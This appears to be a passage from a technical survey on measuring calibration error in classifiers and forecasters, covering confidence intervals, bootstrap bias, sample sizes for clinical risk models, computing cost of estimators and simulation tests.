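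In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) construct an interval that works for both calibrated and miscalibrated models. They start with the usual interval for a miscalibrated model, which for 90% confidence extends 1.645 estimated standard deviations to either side of the debiased estimate. They then adjust the lower end so it doesn't go below zero. The interval includes zero only if the estimate is below a threshold that a calibrated model's estimate would exceed 10% of the time.

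In their simplest simulation, a two-class model makes 100 predictions, and the bins are 0.05 wide. By their formula, the interval includes zero unless the squared estimate is above 0.0105, so the estimated error must be above about 0.10 before the analyst can conclude that the model is miscalibrated.

Sun and colleagues prove that the interval has the right coverage in large samples if the calibration curve is smooth enough and the bins shrink at a suitable rate. For top-label calibration with a limited slope, the number of bins must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ but more slowly than $n$. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 cases each, the 90% intervals were valid for both calibrated and miscalibrated models. Two other general methods also gave valid but much wider intervals.

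Even 10,000 test images can leave noticeable uncertainty about the calibration error of a well-calibrated network. After temperature scaling, a DenseNet-40 network had an estimated calibration error of 1.05% on CIFAR-10, with an interval from 0 to 2.34%. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture had an estimated error of 5.20% (interval 4.26% to 5.99%) with temperature scaling and 7.66% (6.80% to 8.43%) with focal loss, a training method meant to improve calibration. These two intervals don't overlap, which is clear evidence that temperature scaling gave the lower error.

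Sun and colleagues also tested four language models that stated their confidence in answers to 100 multiple-choice questions on business ethics. With 20 bins, the binned ECE was 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%. Their intervals showed significant miscalibration only for the first model. With 100 questions and 20 bins, even a calibrated model would average a binned ECE of about 14% if its predictions were evenly spread, which is close to the second model's 13.9%. The average would be lower for a model that is usually confident.

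All of this applies only to outcomes held out from training. When Sun and colleagues mixed training images into the test set for an overfitted network, the estimated calibration error fell, and it was close to zero when they used training images alone.

### Why the bootstrap doesn't remove the bias

The bootstrap is a popular shortcut that computes the binned ECE on many resamples of the data and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the values. But the observed gaps already include noise, and resampling adds more.

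For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 200 evenly spread predictions, binned ECE with ten bins averages about 0.07. In the resamples, the average rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ to about 0.10, as it does in the simulation behind Kumar and colleagues' correction for absolute error. The middle 95% of the resampled values typically runs from about 0.06 to 0.14. The true error is zero, and drawing more resamples won't bring the interval closer to it.

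Debiasing the estimator before resampling doesn't solve the problem. If all the forecasts in a bin are equal, the debiased estimate averaged over the resamples exactly equals the ordinary squared estimate from the original data, so resampling restores all the noise bias that debiasing removed. This happens because a resample contains copies of the same case, and the copies have identical errors rather than independent ones.

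That probably explains much of what Sun and colleagues found. In their simulations with 100 cases, when the true error was small, bootstrap intervals contained it far less often than they should have. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which excludes zero and so suggests that the model is miscalibrated, while their own interval ran from 0 to 8.3%.

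Drawing outcomes from the stated probabilities avoids the double noise, but it gives the range of estimates that chance would produce if the model were perfectly calibrated, not a confidence interval for the model's actual error.

### Measuring the error closely

Kumar and colleagues ask how many outcomes it takes to estimate a squared error to within half of its true value. They consider a model with $B$ distinct predictions, each used for at least $1/(2B)$ of the cases. If the squared error is $\mathcal{E}^2$, the following numbers of outcomes are enough, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor:

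$$\text{ordinary (plug-in): } \frac{B}{\mathcal{E}^2} \qquad\qquad \text{debiased: } \frac{\sqrt{B}}{\mathcal{E}^2}.$$

The ordinary estimator needs a number of labelled outcomes proportional to $B$. Its noise bias is $Bv/n$, which must be less than half of $\mathcal{E}^2$ before the estimate is usually close enough.

The theorems don't specify the constants, but we can work out an example with the variance formula. This table again uses a model whose predictions lie between 0.3 and 0.7 and are all too high by 0.1, so $\mathcal{E}^2$ is 0.01. It shows roughly how many outcomes are needed for the estimate to fall between 0.005 and 0.015 in 95% of samples.

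| Distinct predictions | Ordinary estimator | Debiased estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 7,500 | 2,100 |

Debiasing slightly reduces the number of labelled outcomes needed with ten distinct predictions and greatly reduces it with 100. As the number of distinct predictions rises from ten to 100, the number of outcomes the debiased estimator needs grows by less than a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, because the first term of the variance doesn't depend on the number of bins.

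The size of the error matters even more. If the same model were off by 0.02 instead of 0.1, the debiased estimator with ten distinct predictions would need about 39,000 outcomes for the same relative accuracy. The better calibrated a model is, the more outcomes it takes to estimate its error to a given relative accuracy, although an analyst may only need to know that the error is below some limit.

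### Sample sizes for clinical risk models

Medical researchers face this problem in external validation, when they test a risk model on new patients. A common rule is to include at least 100 patients who have the event and 100 who don't. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large dataset to see how sample size affected the measured performance of six published models. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

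Later simulations suggest that this is often too few for calibration. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that precise estimates of calibration often need more than 200 events and 200 non-events. The number needed also depends on how widely the predictions are spread, so the same number of events can be enough for one model but too few for another.

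Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how inaccurate a calibration curve estimated from a small sample can be. They took a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed that it was perfectly calibrated, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. The estimated curves ranged from about 60% to 100% for patients given a 90% risk, and from 0% to about 30% for those given a risk below 5%.

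The recommended sample size depends on what the study has to estimate. The ratio of observed to expected events is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities, and it shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. For the covid-19 model, 423 patients are enough for a 95% interval from about 0.90 to 1.12 around a ratio of 1. The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme (a slope below 1) or not extreme enough. An interval of width 0.3 for the slope requires 949 patients.

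Riley and colleagues then simulated calibration curves for several sample sizes to see how much they would vary.

| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves in most regions |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

They consider 949 a sensible target because more than doubling the sample makes the curves only slightly more stable. But if the new patients had a narrower range of risks, estimating the slope would require a sample larger than 949.

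These targets are for the ratio and the slope, not for the true calibration error. With 949 patients and ten bins, the binned ECE of a perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.03, so a hospital that wants to know whether the error is below 0.04 should not rely on that sample size. It can run the same kind of simulation with its own estimator, drawing outcomes for a calibrated model and for one with an error of 0.04, and check whether the two sets of estimates overlap.

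### What can 50 or 200 forecasts show about a person?

Few people have as many resolved predictions as a clinical study. Someone who records one forecast a week has about 50 after a year and 200 after four. The easiest thing to learn from such a record is whether the forecaster is overconfident overall.

A forecaster's overconfidence is the average probability she gives to the outcome she considers likelier, minus the share of forecasts that were right. A 20% chance of rain therefore counts as an 80% chance of a dry day. If she averages 80% and is right 70% of the time, her overconfidence is 0.10.

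Estimating a whole curve is harder because the forecasts are divided among the probability levels. This table gives approximate 95% margins of error when the true frequency is near 70% and each level has the same number of forecasts.

| Forecasts | One overall figure | Each of 3 levels | Each of 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.13 | ±0.22 | ±0.40 |
| 200 | ±0.06 | ±0.11 | ±0.20 |
| 1,000 | ±0.03 | ±0.05 | ±0.09 |

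If a forecaster spreads 50 forecasts evenly over ten probability levels, she has only five outcomes at each level and can learn almost nothing from the calibration curve. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten levels falls outside its 95% margin, and she might then try to correct a bias she doesn't have.

The overall figure can reveal large errors with fairly few outcomes. Suppose a forecaster always says 80% but is right only 60% of the time. With 50 forecasts, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects this about nine times out of ten. If she is right 70% of the time, the same test detects her overconfidence less than half the time with 50 forecasts and about nine times out of ten with 200.

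A good result on 50 forecasts is weak evidence of calibration. If 35 of 50 forecasts made at 70% come true, the estimated gap is zero, but the true frequency could easily be 60% or 80%.

Like a binned ECE with one bin, the overall figure can be zero for a forecaster who is overconfident when she says 90% and underconfident when she says 60%. With 200 forecasts, she can check for this by limiting her forecasts to a few levels, such as 60%, 75% and 90%, or by estimating a calibration slope. She should choose the levels before forecasting, because grouping finished forecasts lets errors within a group cancel.

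All these margins assume that the outcomes are independent, but in a personal record they often aren't. Forecasts about ten seats in the same election can all fail because of one polling error. In the extreme case where 50 forecasts come in groups of five that are always right or wrong together, they contain only as much information as ten independent forecasts, and the margin for the overall figure grows from ±0.13 to about ±0.28.

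## How much computing does each estimator take?

Berta and colleagues timed 17 estimators on a laptop. For 1,000 outcomes, the fastest took 0.06 milliseconds and the slowest took 1.6 seconds. Even 1.6 seconds is short compared with the time needed to collect 1,000 labelled outcomes, so computing time matters mainly when an analyst repeats an estimate many times or has a very large dataset.

### How does the time grow with the number of outcomes?

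Sorting predictions into equal-width bins takes one pass through the data. The program multiplies each prediction by the number of bins and rounds down to find its bin, then updates three totals for that bin: the number of cases, the sum of the predictions and the sum of the outcomes. The time is therefore proportional to the number of outcomes, $n$. The debiased estimator uses the same totals and takes just as long.

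Equal-mass bins and rankECE require sorted predictions. Sorting takes time proportional to $n \log n$, or about 20 comparisons per prediction for a million predictions, and the rest takes a single pass. The computing time is hardly noticeable in practice. Chatterjee and Barber ran a complete calibration test based on rankECE in about 0.02 milliseconds with either 200 or 500 outcomes, so fixed overheads probably took most of that time.

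Kernel estimators compare every prediction with every other one. That is about a million comparisons for 1,000 predictions and 100 million for 10,000, so ten times as much data takes about 100 times as long.

Posocco and Bonnefoy avoid these comparisons by placing the predictions on a grid. Because their estimator smooths with the same bell curve everywhere, a fast Fourier transform can smooth the whole grid at once. With $G$ grid points, this takes time of order $n + G \log G$. Their grid has steps of 0.0003, which gives about 3,300 points, so the smoothing takes on the order of 40,000 operations regardless of the number of outcomes.

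The grid can't distinguish predictions much less than 0.0003 apart, which matters for a confident image classifier that may put most of its scores within 0.0001 of 1. Posocco and Bonnefoy also reflect the data at 0 and 1 to handle the ends of the range, and they say this adds a slight bias. The shortcut doesn't apply directly to the beta kernel of Popordanoska and colleagues, because that kernel changes shape from one prediction to the next.

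V-ECE, which estimates calibration error from held-out outcomes, spends nearly all its computing time fitting recalibration functions. With Beta calibration, a logistic regression with three parameters, it needs only five quick fits, one per fold. The default version makes 40 fits of up to 100 decision trees each, so one estimate can require 4,000 trees.

The next table gives some of Berta and colleagues' times for two-class predictions. Smooth ECE is the estimator with the self-consistent bandwidth.

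| Estimator | Growth with $n$ | Time per 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE, equal-width | $n$ | 0.06 ms |
| Binned ECE, equal-mass | $n \log n$ | 0.10 ms |
| Smooth ECE on a grid of 1,024 points | $n$, plus a fixed cost for the grid | 1.3 ms |
| V-ECE with Beta calibration | roughly $n$ | 3.4 ms |
| Kernel estimator | $n^2$ | 43 ms |
| V-ECE, default | roughly $n$ | 1.6 s |

Default V-ECE does more work than the table shows, because its 40 fits ran in parallel on all ten of the laptop's cores, while Berta and colleagues didn't explicitly parallelize the other methods. On a single core, default V-ECE could take up to 16 seconds.

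The kernel estimator's 43 milliseconds is also hard to extrapolate, because it probably includes the search for a bandwidth. The search tries 20 bandwidths on at most 2,000 predictions, which takes up to 80 million comparisons. The estimate itself takes $n^2$ comparisons for $n$ outcomes, so the search takes more computing than the estimate until there are about 9,000 outcomes. With 100,000 outcomes, the estimate takes 10 billion comparisons, and the search adds less than 1% to that.

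### One estimate, a thousand, or one at every training step

The figures in this table are for 1,000 outcomes and are calculated from the measured times. The last column is for someone who checks a model's calibration on the same 1,000 held-out cases after each of 100,000 training steps.

| Estimator | One estimate | 1,000 bootstrap repetitions | 100,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE, equal-width | 0.06 ms | 0.06 s | 6 s |
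| V-ECE with Beta calibration | 3.4 ms | 3.4 s | 6 min |
| Kernel estimator | 43 ms | 43 s | 71 min |
| V-ECE, default | 1.6 s | 27 min | 45 hours |

Saving 1.6 seconds on a single evaluation doesn't justify choosing a worse estimator. V-ECE can estimate both the absolute and the squared error without extra fits, because both use the same recalibrated predictions. Averaging over 100 random splits removes most of the dependence on how cases are assigned to folds. This takes under three minutes with the default version and a third of a second with Beta calibration.

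Bootstrapping the default version takes about half an hour for one model, which is acceptable, but comparing 50 models would take almost a day. The analyst also has to keep all copies of a resampled case in the same fold. Otherwise the recalibration function can be fitted to the same outcome it is tested on, and the average estimate may exceed the true error.

A much faster method is to fit the functions once, record the profit or loss on each case, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the results vary. This adds almost no time to the original 1.6 seconds. It leaves out the variation from fitting the functions to different data, so the interval may be too narrow.

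During training, the amount of computing depends on how many cases each estimate uses. Popordanoska and colleagues add their kernel estimate to the quantity that training minimizes, so they have to compute it at every step. But they compute it only on the current mini-batch, the small group of cases the network is learning from. A batch of 128 cases has about 16,000 pairs, compared with a million for 1,000 cases.

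On CIFAR-10, computing the estimator at every training step lengthened a pass through the training data from 51.8 to 53 seconds for a ResNet-110 network and from 103.2 to 106.8 seconds for a DenseNet-40. Across the four networks tested, the increase was 1% to 4%. An estimator whose time grows with $n^2$ can therefore add little training time, even when computed at every step, as long as the batches are small.

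Default V-ECE would be too slow to compute at every training step. One step of the ResNet took about 0.15 seconds. Even if V-ECE's time shrank in proportion to the batch size, it would take 0.2 seconds for 128 cases, which would more than double the length of each step. This comparison is rough because the two times were measured on different machines. Binned ECE is fast enough, but Popordanoska and colleagues rule it out as a training target because it isn't differentiable, and gradient descent needs a derivative.

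### Why do bins fail with many classes?

The times so far are for two classes. Estimating top-label calibration error with more classes takes about as long, because each case still has one probability to put in a bin. Estimating class-wise calibration error repeats the binary calculation for each class, so the time grows in proportion to the number of classes.

Full multiclass calibration requires binning the whole list of class probabilities. If we divide each class's probability into ten bins, the grid for $K$ classes has $10^K$ cells. Most of these cells must be empty because the probabilities add up to 1.

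| Classes | Cells a prediction can fall into | Outcomes for an average of 20 per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 92,377 | 1.8 million |

The main obstacle is too few cases per cell, not computing time. A program that stores only the occupied cells can sort the cases into them in one pass. But with 5,000 cases and ten classes, at least 94% of the cells are empty, and many of the others may hold a single case, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. Real predictions cluster in fewer cells, which helps somewhat. In simulations with four and eight classes, Popordanoska and colleagues found that binned estimates were still poor with 20,000 cases.

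A kernel estimator compares pairs of probability lists using a measure of similarity, so it doesn't have to list the cells. Adding classes leaves the number of pairs the same and makes each comparison take a little longer. Berta and colleagues measured 44 milliseconds per 1,000 outcomes on datasets with 3 to 26 classes, almost the same as with two.

Recalibration methods avoid the cells by fitting a function to the whole list. Temperature scaling has one parameter regardless of the number of classes, and V-ECE using it took 13 milliseconds per 1,000 outcomes. Structured matrix scaling, which also lets each class's score affect the others, has 702 parameters for 26 classes and took 102 milliseconds. The default version took 2.5 seconds.

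These methods make the computation manageable, but they don't make up for a lack of data. With ten classes, few predictions are close to any given list of probabilities, so a kernel must average over less similar predictions. A recalibration function instead relies on its assumed form where data are sparse.

### What do faster versions give up?

The unbiased estimator of kernel calibration error averages weighted products of residuals over all pairs of the $n$ cases. Widmann and colleagues also give an unbiased version that takes time proportional to $n$ because it uses each case in only one pair. More generally, the analyst can split the cases into small blocks and compare only cases in the same block. Another option is to draw, say, $10n$ pairs at random.

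These shortcuts make the estimate noisier but don't change its average. For a calibrated model, the products from two different pairs are uncorrelated, even if the pairs share a case, so the estimate's standard deviation depends only on the number of pairs and is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

| Pairs used with 1,000 outcomes | Number of pairs | Standard deviation relative to all pairs |
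|---|---|---|
| All | 499,500 | 1 |
| $10n$ at random | 10,000 | 7 |
| Blocks of two | 500 | 32 |

With blocks of two, an estimate from 1,000 outcomes is about as noisy as the full method's estimate from only 32, which makes them a poor choice when labels cost money. The loss is smaller for a clearly miscalibrated model, because the noise in the full estimate then also shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In experiments with predictions of continuous quantities, *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) confirmed that blocks of two save a lot of time but increase the error and variance of the estimate. A calibration test based on them was also less likely to detect miscalibration.

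With two classes and the Laplace kernel $e^{-|p-q|}$, there is no need to give up any accuracy. We sort the predictions, write $r_j$ for the residual of the $j$-th case, start with $A_1 = 0$ and compute

$$A_j = e^{-(p_j - p_{j-1})}\,(A_{j-1} + r_{j-1}).$$

The sum of $r_j A_j$ over all cases exactly equals the weighted sum over all pairs, because the kernel's value for two distant predictions is the product of its values for the steps between them. After sorting, 1,000 outcomes take 999 steps instead of 499,500 products. This method doesn't work for a Gaussian kernel, which doesn't factor this way, or for lists of several probabilities, which have no natural order.

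For calibration tests, rankECE also avoids the trade-off. The kernel test that uses all pairs has no simple formula for its threshold, so Chatterjee and Barber set it with 100 bootstrap resamples. With 500 outcomes, the whole kernel test took 60 milliseconds, and the large-sample rankECE test took 0.025 milliseconds. In their simulations, the two tests detected miscalibration about equally often.

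### Faster algorithms for smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error is slow to compute directly because it requires a search for the best weighting function. The search is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that general software can solve. It has one constraint for each pair of predictions, which prevents their weights from differing by more than the predictions do.

Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, point out that it is enough to constrain neighbouring predictions, because limiting each step between neighbours also limits the sum of several steps. For 1,000 different predictions, this reduces the number of pairs to constrain from 499,500 to 999. They then rewrite the task as a minimum-cost flow problem on a network and solve it by working through the predictions in order. This takes time of order $n \log^2 n$, whereas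 general solvers take more than $n^2$.

The next table gives their average times in seconds.

| Outcomes | General linear program solver | Commercial network flow solver | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| 8,192 | 6.51 | 0.539 | 0.307 |
| 32,768 | 245 | 3.19 | 2.05 |

With 1,024 outcomes, the choice of solver hardly matters. With 32,768 outcomes, a thousand bootstrap repetitions would take almost three days with the general solver and 34 minutes with the new algorithm. The two methods' results agree to within a billionth.

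The lower distance from calibration is harder to compute than smooth calibration error, which matches it only to within a factor of two either way. General-purpose software failed to give stable results with more than about 500 outcomes, so Hu and colleagues compute the distance approximately, in time of order $n \log n/\varepsilon^2$ for a permitted error of $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the time. Sampling noise is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so there is little point in making $\varepsilon$ much smaller than that.

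### Paying for better settings

Choosing an estimator's settings from the data can take more computing than the estimate itself. *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (2024) proposes choosing them by cross-validation, which multiplies the work by the number of folds and the number of settings tried. Five folds and 20 bandwidths require 100 evaluations, compared with one for a default bandwidth. The score used to compare settings also uses all pairs of cases, but leaving some pairs out makes its computing time proportional to $n$.

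Tuning a kernel estimator by cross-validation on a few thousand outcomes takes seconds or minutes. Tuning default V-ECE the same way, with 20 versions of its recalibration function and five folds, would take almost three minutes per 1,000 outcomes if each fold took as long as a full estimate. Repeating the tuning for 1,000 bootstrap samples of 1,000 outcomes each would take about 45 hours, so an analyst who needs the bootstrap would have to choose the settings once and use them for every sample.

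## How can an estimator be tested on small samples with a known answer?

To measure an estimator's accuracy, we need a forecaster whose true calibration error we know. Real data never provide one, so researchers invent forecasters by choosing how the predictions are distributed and how often the event happens at each prediction. These two choices determine the true error. Researchers then draw many small samples, apply the estimator to each one, and compare the estimates with the true value.

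Suppose a forecaster's predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, and events given probability $p$ happen with frequency $p^2$. The gap at $p$ is $p - p^2$, so the true calibration error is

$$\int_0^1 (p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.167.$$

To create a sample of 50 cases, a program picks 50 random predictions between 0 and 1 and gives each prediction $p$ an outcome that is 1 with probability $p^2$. It creates 1,000 samples this way and runs the estimator on each. The bias is the average of the 1,000 estimates minus the true calibration error, 0.167, and the standard deviation of the estimates measures their scatter.

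Popordanoska and colleagues work in the opposite order, which makes it easy to test forecasts with many classes. They draw random probabilities and then draw outcomes from them, so these probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Then they distort the probabilities with a known formula and give the estimator only the distorted ones. Their formula divides the log-probabilities by 0.6 and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1, which turns a two-class probability of 0.80 into 0.91. The event still happens 80% of the time, so the gap there is 0.11. The original probabilities are the true frequencies as long as the formula never turns two different forecasts into the same one.

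### An exact test with 50 questions

Some forecasters are simple enough to test without a simulation. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on each of 50 questions, and the events really happen with frequency $t$. The number of events then follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(k \text{ events}) = \binom{50}{k}\, t^k (1-t)^{50-k}.$$

If $k$ events happen, the plug-in estimate (the binned ECE with one bin) is $|k/50 - 0.8|$. The debiased estimate of the squared error is

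$$\left(\frac{k}{50} - 0.8\right)^2 - \frac{1}{49}\cdot\frac{k}{50}\left(1 - \frac{k}{50}\right).$$

There are only 51 possible values of $k$, so a spreadsheet can multiply each estimate by its probability and add up the products. The next table gives the results for a calibrated forecaster, whose events happen 80% of the time, and an overconfident one, whose events happen 70% of the time.

| | Calibrated | Overconfident |
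|---|---|---|
| True absolute error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Plug-in estimate, average | 0.045 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in estimate, standard deviation | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Plug-in estimate, share of samples above the truth | 86% | 43% |
| True squared error | 0 | 0.010 |
| Debiased squared estimate, average | 0 | 0.010 |
| Debiased squared estimate, standard deviation | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Debiased squared estimate, share of samples above the truth | 30% | 32% |

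As in the earlier examples, the plug-in estimate is biased mainly when the forecaster is calibrated. The debiased estimate is exactly right on average in both cases, but a single estimate can be far off. For the overconfident forecaster, the standard deviation of the debiased estimate is larger than the true value. The estimate is too low in about two samples out of three, and fewer but larger overestimates balance this in the average.

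These figures are a good check on a computer program. If a plug-in estimator doesn't average 0.045 over many samples from the calibrated forecaster, the code contains a mistake. To check a program that uses several bins, we can use an exact formula from Chatterjee and Barber. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the squared binned estimate with $B$ equal-width bins and $n$ outcomes averages

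$$\frac{B}{6n}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^n\right).$$

With 20 outcomes and ten bins, this is 0.073.

The 50-question test is of little use for choosing an estimator. The forecaster uses only one probability, so opposite errors can't cancel and the number of bins doesn't matter. We need more varied predictions to test how cancellation and the number of bins affect an estimator.

### What happened on 540 synthetic models?

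Posocco and Bonnefoy ran what they describe as the first systematic test of this kind. They built 45 artificial populations, five for each combination of 2, 5 or 7 classes and 2, 5 or 7 measurements per case. Every class was a mixture of four bell-shaped clusters with random centres and shapes. For each population, they trained four types of model (logistic regression, naive Bayes, a support vector classifier and a random forest) on three training sets of 300 cases each. This gave 45 × 4 × 3 = 540 models, each with its own distribution of predictions.

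For each model, they drew 200 evaluation sets at each of several sizes between 30 and 500 cases. They divided the absolute difference between each estimate and the true error by the true error, then took the 95th percentile of these relative errors. The final score at each size is the median of this percentile over the 540 models. It measures how bad an unlucky estimate is for a typical model, but it doesn't separate bias from scatter or show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Berta and colleagues point out that dividing by the true error makes the relative errors very large when a model is nearly calibrated. Taking the median limits the influence of such models.

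For top-label calibration, the kernel estimator with Silverman's rule was best at almost every sample size. With more than 300 cases, many of the estimators did about equally well. Equal-mass bins did worse than the usual equal-width bins, which Posocco and Bonnefoy think is due to higher variance.

They also tried dividing each prediction between the two nearest bins. If two bins have their centres at 0.65 and 0.75, a prediction of 0.68 counts 70% towards the first and 30% towards the second. This improved the estimates with both types of bins.

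For class-wise calibration with fewer than 100 cases, equal-mass bins with divided predictions and as many bins as the square root of the sample size seemed to work best. With more cases, the same estimator did best with a small fixed number of bins. Silverman's rule worked less well here, probably because most class probabilities were close to 0 or 1. In both settings, the square-root rule seemed to add bins slightly too fast, which fits the cube-root rule for binned ECE.

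Two numbers in this study need checking. The first is the "true" error itself, which is a binned ECE with 2,000 bins on 2 million cases. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions, the noise bias of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2{,}000}{\pi \times 2{,}000{,}000}} \times 0.39 \approx 0.01.$$

The study would therefore record a true error of about 0.01 for a model whose error is 0. This matters little for a model that is off by 0.05 everywhere, because that gap is at least three times the noise in a bin of 1,000 cases. Models trained on only 300 cases are probably often that badly calibrated. But the study could have removed most of the noise by averaging the exact probability of each class, which the formulas for the clusters give for every case, instead of averaging random outcomes.

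The second number is the size of the errors in the smallest samples, which Posocco and Bonnefoy call very high and put at "around 10% of the true value". That can't be right. Suppose every prediction is 0.10 too high and the events happen about half of the time. With 30 cases, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.09. Even with a single bin, 5% of the estimates of the signed gap would miss by more than 0.18, which is 180% of the true error. For 95% of them to fall within 10% of the truth, the true error would have to be about 1.8, and it can't be larger than 1. Their graph has a logarithmic scale, so they may have misread a power of ten. Their advice not to evaluate calibration on so few cases makes more sense if the errors are ten times larger than they wrote.

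### Simulations fitted to image classifiers

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* bases its simulations on ten real image classifiers. For each one, the researchers fitted a beta distribution to the top-label probabilities and a calibration curve chosen as the best of 12 simple formulas. For a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the best formula multiplies the log-odds by 0.26, so when this network gives a probability of 99%, it is right only 77% of the time. The researchers calculated the true calibration error (in its root-mean-square form) from the two fits and compared it with the average estimate over 1,000 simulated datasets. They call this method "bias by construction". They focus on bias because an analyst can estimate variance by resampling real data but can't see the bias.

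The simulated classifiers only roughly resemble the real ones. For the six networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the average binned ECE on simulated data was 12% to 39% higher than the real network's value. For the four trained on CIFAR-100, it was 7% to 15% lower. The paper describes these values as relatively close. The comparison of estimators is still valid because each simulated classifier's true error is known exactly, but the differences make it less certain that the same estimator would be best on the real networks.

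Equal-mass bins had lower bias in these simulations, whereas Posocco and Bonnefoy found that they gave larger errors for top-label calibration. The results may be compatible, because the simulations measured only bias, while Posocco and Bonnefoy also counted scatter. The distributions of predictions were also very different. In the CIFAR-10 simulations, the bias with equal-width bins grew with the sample size. The researchers suggest that larger samples are more likely to include a few cases in the nearly empty lower bins, where the averages are poor.

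The two most accurate estimators were the monotonic sweep, which adds bins until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next, and the debiased estimator with 15 bins. With equal-mass bins, the average size of the bias was 0.347 for the sweep and 0.504 for the debiased estimator. The text gives no unit, but these must be percentage points, as in the paper's graphs, because as probabilities they would be larger than the networks' calibration errors. The biases are therefore about 0.0035 and 0.0050 as probabilities. The difference of 0.0015 is statistically clear but far smaller than the random scatter in a single binned estimate at 200 outcomes.

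The order reverses for perfectly calibrated models, where the debiased estimator has less bias than the sweep. The sweep can't give a negative estimate, so its average is above the true error of zero. It also tends to use too many bins for these models, when four or fewer would be best.

All the fitted curves rise steadily, which favours the sweep because it assumes that the true curve never falls. Suppose instead that predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true frequency is

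$$p + 0.1\sin(10\pi p).$$

This curve crosses the diagonal repeatedly, and the true calibration error is 0.064. With unlimited data, the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next for any number of equal-mass bins up to nine, but not with ten. The sweep therefore stops at nine bins and gives an estimate of 0.036, just over half the true error. Chatterjee and Barber test estimators on harder curves. One adds ten bumps, alternately up and down, to the diagonal, and another oscillates faster as the prediction rises.

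The kernel estimator in these simulations had by far the most bias on all three image datasets, although it had worked well on bell-shaped synthetic data. The kernel estimator that did best in Posocco and Bonnefoy's tests was also tested on data from bell-shaped clusters. The two estimators use different kernels, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a good result on one kind of synthetic data doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

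### Less bias can mean larger errors

An estimator with less bias isn't always closer to the truth on a single sample. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) tests bias corrections and measures both bias and closeness to the truth on single samples. It studies the integrated calibration index, which is common in medical research. The index estimates the true absolute error without bins by fitting a smooth calibration curve and averaging its absolute distance from the diagonal.

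They call the noise bias "folding", because taking the absolute value folds the negative part of the noise over to the positive side. If the measured gap follows a normal distribution with mean $e$ (the true gap) and standard deviation $\sigma$, its absolute value averages

$$\mu(e,\sigma) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; e^{-e^2/(2\sigma^2)} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

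where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the $e$ with an exponent is the usual constant 2.718. For the forecaster with 50 questions, this formula gives 0.045 for a true gap of 0 and 0.103 for a true gap of 0.10, the same as the exact calculation to three decimals.

Their best correction inverts the formula to find the true gap that would produce the measured gap on average. If the measured gap is below $0.8\sigma$, the average that noise alone produces, the corrected gap is zero. The "global inversion" version shrinks the whole curve's distance from the diagonal by a single factor instead of correcting each point separately.

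To test this, they simulated patients whose log-odds of having an event were $x + ax^2$, where $x$ is a random measurement. They fitted a logistic model without the $x^2$ term to 1,000 patients, which makes it miscalibrated when $a$ isn't zero, and evaluated it on 250 to 4,000 new patients. In a second set of simulations, the fitted model left out the product of two measurements instead. They calculated the true calibration error of every fitted model by numerical integration and repeated each scenario 1,000 times. They also tested a perfectly calibrated case by using the true formula as the model.

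The next table gives averages over all sample sizes for two ways of fitting the smooth curve. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimate and the true value.

| | Local regression, uncorrected | Local regression, corrected | Additive model, uncorrected | Additive model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, calibrated model | 0.0245 | 0.0083 | 0.0184 | 0.0089 |
| Average size of bias, miscalibrated models | 0.0087 | 0.0024 | 0.0052 | 0.0030 |
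| Mean absolute error, miscalibrated models | 0.0127 | 0.0124 | 0.0109 | 0.0120 |

The correction clearly improves the estimates for calibrated models. For miscalibrated models, it removes 72% of the bias with local regression, but the estimates are hardly any closer to the truth. With the additive model, it removes 42% of the bias but increases the mean absolute error by 10%.

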